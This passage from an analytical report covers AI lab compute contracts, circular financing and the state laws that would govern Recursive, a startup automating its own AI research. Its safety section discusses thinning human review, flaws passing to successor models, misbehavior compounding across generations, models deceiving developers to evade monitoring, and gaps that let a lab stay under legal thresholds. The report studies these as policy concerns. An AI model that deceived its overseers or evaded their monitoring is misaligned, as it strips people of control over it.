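| Anthropic and SpaceX, original terms | Nearly $45 billion | $1.25 billion | 10 days |
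| Anthropic and SpaceX, October terms | Up to $120.5 billion | $3.1 billion | 4 days |

The SpaceX contract also gives a rough idea of what large customers pay per chip. Under terms SpaceX published in June, Anthropic paid $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is about $3,846 per chip per month, or about $5.27 per hour if the chips run all the time. At the same price, Recursive's $410 million would buy about 78 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 3,000 chips for three years.

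This is an imperfect guide to Recursive's price. Some of SpaceX's chips are newer and more powerful than the H100, and Anthropic can leave early, an option suppliers usually charge for. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's short-term computing, which cost $5.0 billion in one quarter, is more expensive than its long-term capacity. Still, if one of the world's largest buyers pays over $5 an hour, $3 would be a good price for Recursive.

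Anthropic and Recursive differ in how they can afford their computing. Anthropic had committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future computing and infrastructure by October (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic is betting that its sales will keep growing quickly. Recursive had raised its money in advance, so it can pay even if it never sells anything. But it has almost no revenue to replace the money it spends, whereas Anthropic earned about two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter.

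### Which contracts a lab can leave

The totals in the table overstate what some of these labs have to pay. After the first three months, either Reflection or SpaceX can end their agreement with 90 days' notice. If Reflection left as soon as it could, it would pay roughly $900 million for about six months. That is 14% of the $6.3 billion total, but still more than twice the value of Recursive's entire contract.

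Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX have a similar clause. Under the October terms, neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. Anthropic then has to pay for another 90 days.

An early exit protects the lab if it runs short of money, but SpaceX can use it too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX has its own use for the machines. According to its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), it was training its next Grok model at Colossus II, one of the two sites that serve Anthropic. A lab on 90 days' notice could therefore lose its computing mid-project.

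Anthropic's contracts with the big cloud companies are much stricter. If it spends less than it promised Google, it has to pay the difference, and similar terms apply at Amazon, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Cloud companies usually ask for minimum commitments like these. But Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), so a late data center delays its payments as well as its research.

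Recursive's contract is more likely to resemble Anthropic's with Amazon than Reflection's with SpaceX, because Amazon is the supplier in both and AWS normally has large customers commit to a level of spending. If so, Recursive owes the full $410 million but has less reason to fear that AWS will take the machines back.

### Circular financing

Financing is circular when a supplier's investment in a customer comes back to it as sales. Suppose a cloud company invests $100 million in a startup, which spends it all on using the cloud company's machines. If running those machines costs $60 million, the cloud company reports $100 million of sales and $40 million of profit, although no outside customer has paid anything. It has $60 million less cash and owns shares in the startup. It would be in the same position if it had swapped computing for shares directly, but its sales would then probably attract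 less attention.

Investors worry that sales paid for with a supplier's own money can make the industry look healthier than it is, because they are weak evidence of demand for AI. They also worry that these deals tie companies' fortunes together, since a lab's failure would leave its suppliers without both a customer and the money they put into it. OpenAI drew particular concern in 2025. The Associated Press reported that it had taken on more than $1 trillion of obligations without making a profit, and couldn't yet afford the infrastructure its backers were building. Sam Altman, its chief executive, dismissed this as "breathless concern" and said that revenue was growing steeply.

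In the large deals, suppliers' investments would cover only part of the bill:

- Amazon's first $15 billion for OpenAI equals 15% of the $100 billion extension. If Amazon pays the full $50 billion, its investment will equal half.
- Nvidia invested $800 million in Reflection, which is renting Nvidia chips that SpaceX bought. That would pay for just over five months of the contract.
- AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and supply computing expected to cost more than $20 billion, so its investment would cover at most a quarter.

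Most of the money therefore has to come from the labs' customers or other investors. This makes the sales more genuine than in the $100 million example, but it also means a supplier's investment can't save a lab whose revenue falls short.

Defenders of these deals usually say that chips are scarce and labs need them urgently. A supplier that owns part of a lab has an extra reason to serve it early, and may know more about it than an ordinary seller would. For example, Nvidia invested in SSI after seeing some of its secret research, even though SSI had released no notable models or papers. Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling up and that "a big Nvidia computer" would make this possible.

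The computing shortage also limits what a supplier loses if a customer leaves. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity, or use that capacity for its own models. That is probably true if only one customer leaves, but if several large labs cut their spending together, the shortage could end just when suppliers needed new customers.

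The worry about circular financing hardly applies to Recursive. Amazon has no shares in it, so Amazon is not funding AWS's own sales. Nvidia might get back a little of its investment if AWS buys Nvidia chips to serve Recursive, but AWS has nearly sold out of large blocks of capacity, so it would probably have bought the same chips anyway. Alphabet's investment through GV is helping to pay one of Google Cloud's main competitors rather than Google Cloud itself.

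The scarcity defense applies more strongly if the contract reserves chips for Recursive. A startup also seems able to secure a deal of this size without giving its supplier equity. It probably couldn't do so for a contract ten or twenty times as large, because few investors would give that much cash to a company with one free product.

### What AWS gains

The money matters little to AWS. Tom's Hardware put Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at about $200 billion. At that rate, Amazon spends $410 million in about 18 hours.

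AWS gains a well-known customer in a new field. The Next Web argues that AWS can use Recursive to attract labs that are still choosing a cloud company. AWS has already missed out on David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which has raised considerably more than Recursive and has gone to one of AWS's two main rivals, Microsoft's Azure or Google Cloud.

A small customer may also become a large one. If Recursive grew until it spent as much at AWS as Anthropic has promised to, its spending would equal 268 contracts like this one. Moving to another cloud company would get harder as Recursive tuned more of its software to AWS's machines. Many such startups will fail, but one customer of that size would make up for a lot of failures, especially when the startups pay their own bills.

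The plan to develop infrastructure together may be worth more to AWS than the first contract. Automated research involves many short experiments that start and stop as results come in, so it uses computers differently from a chatbot. If AWS learns to run this work well, it can sell the same service to others. Recursive's skill at writing kernels could also help other AWS customers move their software to Trainium, though neither company has announced such work.

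Recursive has to be careful about what it shares with AWS. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with it, could put their own computing needs first and might learn about its business from what it buys. Recursive has the same problem on a smaller scale, and it would lose more from AWS learning its research methods if it had little else to sell.

### When investors turn cautious

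Even Amazon's shares were down about 8% for the year when it announced its investment in OpenAI, as investors weighed how soon spending on AI would pay off, according to Tom's Hardware. Such doubts matter more to a young company that will need to raise money again.

A fall in AI shares could lower Recursive's valuation even though it is a private company, because investors often judge private companies by the prices of similar public ones. The money it raised in May would not be affected, but it would have to sell more of itself to raise the same amount again. At the May valuation, raising another $410 million would mean selling 8.1% of the company. That would rise to 10.5% if investors cut the valuation by a quarter, and to 15% if they cut it by half.

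A fixed commitment also makes it harder to cut spending. Most startups lay off staff when they run short of money, but Recursive has very few employees. If it pays AWS $137 million a year and spends $40 million on everything else, halving the other costs would cut total spending by only 11%. A lab that can end its computing contract with 90 days' notice could cut its largest bill within months.

Recursive might also end up paying too much. If investors stopped funding AI labs, demand for chips could fall, and rental prices with it. Suppose Recursive had fixed its price at $3 per GPU-hour, so that $410 million bought about 137 million GPU-hours. If the market price fell to $2 soon afterward, a competitor could buy the same amount for $273 million. There is little sign of this yet, since AWS had sold most of its large blocks for 2027 by October, but prices could still fall during the three-year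 contract.

Labs that depend on their suppliers' investments face a different risk. If part of Amazon's remaining $35 billion for OpenAI does depend on a stock market listing, a long fall in AI shares could delay the money while OpenAI still had to pay AWS. Recursive can pay for its first contract without new investment. The larger deals that Socher expects are much more exposed to a fall in AI shares, because Recursive would have to raise the money for them at whatever valuation investors would then accept.

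## What safety rules apply to a lab that automates its own research?

Very few safety rules apply to a lab like Recursive. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but Recursive's only model so far is much too small to be covered. The AWS contract could pay for one training run large enough for the laws to apply. Even then, Recursive would face the heavier duties only if it earned more than $500 million a year. The company promises to put safety first, but it doesn't appear to have published a policy that explains how.

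### Why automated research is a safety concern

When AI runs the research, people check a smaller share of it. Recursive's contract might pay for 1.5 million five-minute training tests a day. If all 25 employees did nothing but read results, at 100 a day each, they would read one test in 600, and the system would have to evaluate the rest.

Larger labs already have a version of this problem. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and that human review has become a bottleneck. Claude now reviews code too, and Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That would have helped, since good engineers had missed those bugs, but most would still have got through.

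Flaws can also pass from one system to its successor. An AI that helps build the next version may choose the training data, write the tests and decide which candidate to keep. If it has a blind spot, its tests may miss the same flaw in its successor. This matters for Recursive because its system, according to GV, is supposed to write its own benchmarks.

If a model acted against its developers' wishes in one task out of 1,000, and that rate doubled with each successor, it would reach nearly 13% after seven generations. If the rate halved instead, the problem would almost disappear. Anthropic thinks its models might discover better safety methods than people have, or their rare misbehavior might grow "more frequent but less understood" until people lost control of them.

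### What Recursive says about safety

On its home page, Recursive promises to "prioritize safety" and to maximize the benefits of its system while reducing the risks. In Amazon's announcement of the deal, Recursive describes its AI as running experiments on "how to safely improve itself". Recursive doesn't explain in either statement what would count as unsafe or who could stop an experiment.

Clune, a Recursive co-founder, gives the fullest account in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. Clune takes the dangers seriously and warns that open-ended algorithms carry their own risks because they are creative and can surprise the people who run them. Clune gives three reasons for doing the work anyway. Superintelligence could cure diseases and create abundance. Someone will build self-improving AI in any case, so people who care about safety should be involved. And the same methods,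 such as rainbow teaming, can make AI safer by exposing a model's weaknesses.

The third reason is the most concrete, because Clune and colleagues have published methods of this kind. One of them, Automated Capability Discovery, uses a model to look for surprising abilities and failures in AI models. But finding failures makes a system safer only if someone acts on them. Clune promises that Recursive will expand its safety work as its technology gets more powerful, but doesn't say what would trigger the expansion.

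Socher is more relaxed about the risks. In an interview with Thought Economics, *From Feature Engineering to Superintelligence*, he says Recursive wants AI to improve itself with "much, much less human intervention" than any other lab allows. He also argues that having several superintelligences would push the risk of catastrophe toward zero. He reasons that any system has a limited number of weak points and AI will make it very cheap to attack each one, so defenders can attack their own systems first and fix every weakness they find.

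This argument works better against outside attackers than against a flaw in the defender's own AI, because a flawed AI might overlook the weaknesses it was supposed to find. Fixing weaknesses can also take much longer than finding them. Anthropic reports that one of its models found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that patching them then became the bottleneck.

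Recursive doesn't appear to have published a safety framework, tests of Flint for dangerous abilities, or any description of a safety team. Its checks for reward hacking protect the accuracy of its results rather than test whether a system is dangerous. The company may have unpublished policies, and with about 25 employees it may not need a separate safety team. OpenAI, which is far larger, has advertised for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*.

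### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which phases in its main duties between 2027 and 2028.

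All three laws use the same two tests. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) calculations. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
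|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when it releases a frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Same |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes (from 2028 in Illinois) |
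| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Pay for an independent audit every year | No | Illinois only, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | None in California or New York | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones in New York |

"Catastrophic risk" here means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if the deception clearly raises catastrophic risk. This duty is the most relevant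 to automated research.

Recursive currently has none of these duties because it has not released, or announced that it is training, a model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train. Flint probably took at most 1.8 million GPU-hours, less than 3% of what is needed to train a frontier model. California and Illinois also encourage companies to report incidents involving smaller models, but only if those companies are already frontier developers. SB 53's special protections for employees who report catastrophic risks also apply only at frontier developers.

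The $650 million that Recursive raised doesn't count as revenue. Alphabet's revenue would count only if Alphabet controlled Recursive, and GV's stake looks too small for that, since all the investors in the May round together probably bought about 14%. The test uses the previous year's revenue, and Recursive has earned almost nothing in 2026, so it can't become a large frontier developer before 2028, whatever it trains in 2027.

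New York's original RAISE Act would have treated Recursive differently. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A company that could pay for such a run would have had to follow the rules even with no sales. Lawmakers then replaced this test with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

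### Could the AWS contract pay for a frontier model?

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion calculations per second at the 16-bit precision developers commonly use for training, but in practice it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 40% of its top speed, or about 396 trillion calculations per second, 10^26 calculations take 2.5 × 10^11 GPU-seconds, or about 70 million GPU-hours.

At $3 per GPU-hour, that costs about $210 million, just over half of Recursive's contract. At $5 it costs about $350 million, and above about $5.84 it costs more than the whole contract. The price therefore determines whether Recursive could train a frontier model with this money and still have much left for research.

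The run would also take about 18 months on 5,200 chips, leaving none for anything else. Using 20,000 chips would cut this to about five months, if AWS had them available. Recursive is unlikely to use the contract this way, since its approach depends on running many experiments.

Reaching the threshold may cost less than this estimate, because all three laws count calculations regardless of precision, and an H100 performs 8-bit calculations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Recursive's system used 8-bit calculations for part of its NanoGPT program, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic警告的递归AI，田渊栋新公司刚刚走出了「第一步」* (2026). A run that used only 8-bit calculations would reach 10^26 in about 35 million GPU-hours, or $105 million at $3 an hour. Most real runs mix 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, so their cost would fall in between.

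### How the laws count experiments and fine-tuning

The total for a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other material changes. None of the laws mentions the small experiments that come before a run or the computing that agents use to plan it, so on a plain reading these don't count. Recursive could therefore spend all $410 million on millions of short experiments without becoming a frontier developer, even though, at $3 an hour, they would total almost 2 × 10^26 calculations.

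Whether a version counts as a frontier model also depends on how Recursive builds it. Suppose every version takes 10 million GPU-hours. If Recursive keeps modifying the same model, the total reaches 80 million hours with the eighth version, which makes it a frontier model. If Recursive trains each version from scratch, the count restarts every time and no version passes the threshold. But the eighth version could be equally capable either way, because the system can reuse everything it learned from the first seven.

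Recursive could instead fine-tune a large model that another company had already trained. California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, so a small amount of fine-tuning would probably not make Recursive one. The Illinois definition leaves out that wording and might apply more easily.

The rules also have a gap for internal use. A company has to publish a report on a frontier model when it makes the model available to others. If Recursive trained such a model and used it only for its own research, it wouldn't have to publish anything about it. It would still have to report critical incidents, but only large developers have to assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Much of the risk at a company whose main product is automated research comes from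 internal use.

### What larger labs have promised

In its June essay, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop work on the most advanced AI. It expects that it would pause if other labs at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Verification would be hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic thinks one lab pausing alone would achieve much less and would mainly change which lab was in front.

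By autumn, Anthropic's chief executive wanted to slow down without waiting for such a system. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that labs should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment and also said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

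The two-week waiting period gives Anthropic time to study a new model before it starts to influence its successors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise inadequate. If reaching extremely powerful AI requires six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, as Häggström supposes, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days.

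Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Anthropic's steps but wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

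Amodei wants a law that would make other labs slow down too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposed principles, which include outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees and a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If the speed limit applied to small companies, it would affect Recursive more than anything in current state laws.

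### Should small labs face the same limits?

The argument for holding Recursive to the same limits as larger labs is that it wants less human involvement than any other lab and has few people to review what its system does. Revenue is a poor measure of this risk, since a lack of sales doesn't make a model safer. Small labs could also catch up if only the large ones slowed down, and Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers do so.

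A fixed threshold also becomes easier to stay under as training becomes more efficient, which is what Recursive is working on. If the computing needed to match today's frontier models falls 2.5-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues found for GPT-2, a model that needs 10^26 calculations now would need about 6 × 10^24 in three years. That is about 4.5 million GPU-hours, or $13 million at $3 an hour. Recursive could then build several such models a year without any of the three laws applying.

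But Recursive is far from the frontier. Its only model runs on a laptop, and its June results were small improvements on narrow problems. A two-week wait at Recursive would do little to slow the most capable systems, which belong to companies with hundreds of times as much computing. Compliance also costs a small company proportionally more. Two full-time compliance staff would be 8% of Recursive's workforce, and rules that only large companies can easily afford may protect those companies from competition. California's legislators did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier, but they accepted that such companies might pose catastrophic risks later and that the state might then need new laws.

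At Recursive's present scale, the second case is stronger on audits and mandatory waiting periods but much weaker on a short public safety plan, which would cost almost nothing beside a $410 million computing contract. The plan could state which dangerous abilities Recursive tests for, what result would make it stop an experiment, and who decides. The company should certainly have one before it trains a model using close to 10^26 operations. At that point, its lack of sales would be little reason to exempt it from assessing internal risks.

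California could close part of this gap. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must prefer tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that companies can apply before training. A computing threshold meets those conditions fairly well. A test of how much of a lab's research runs without people would address the concern more directly, but it would be much harder to write and check.
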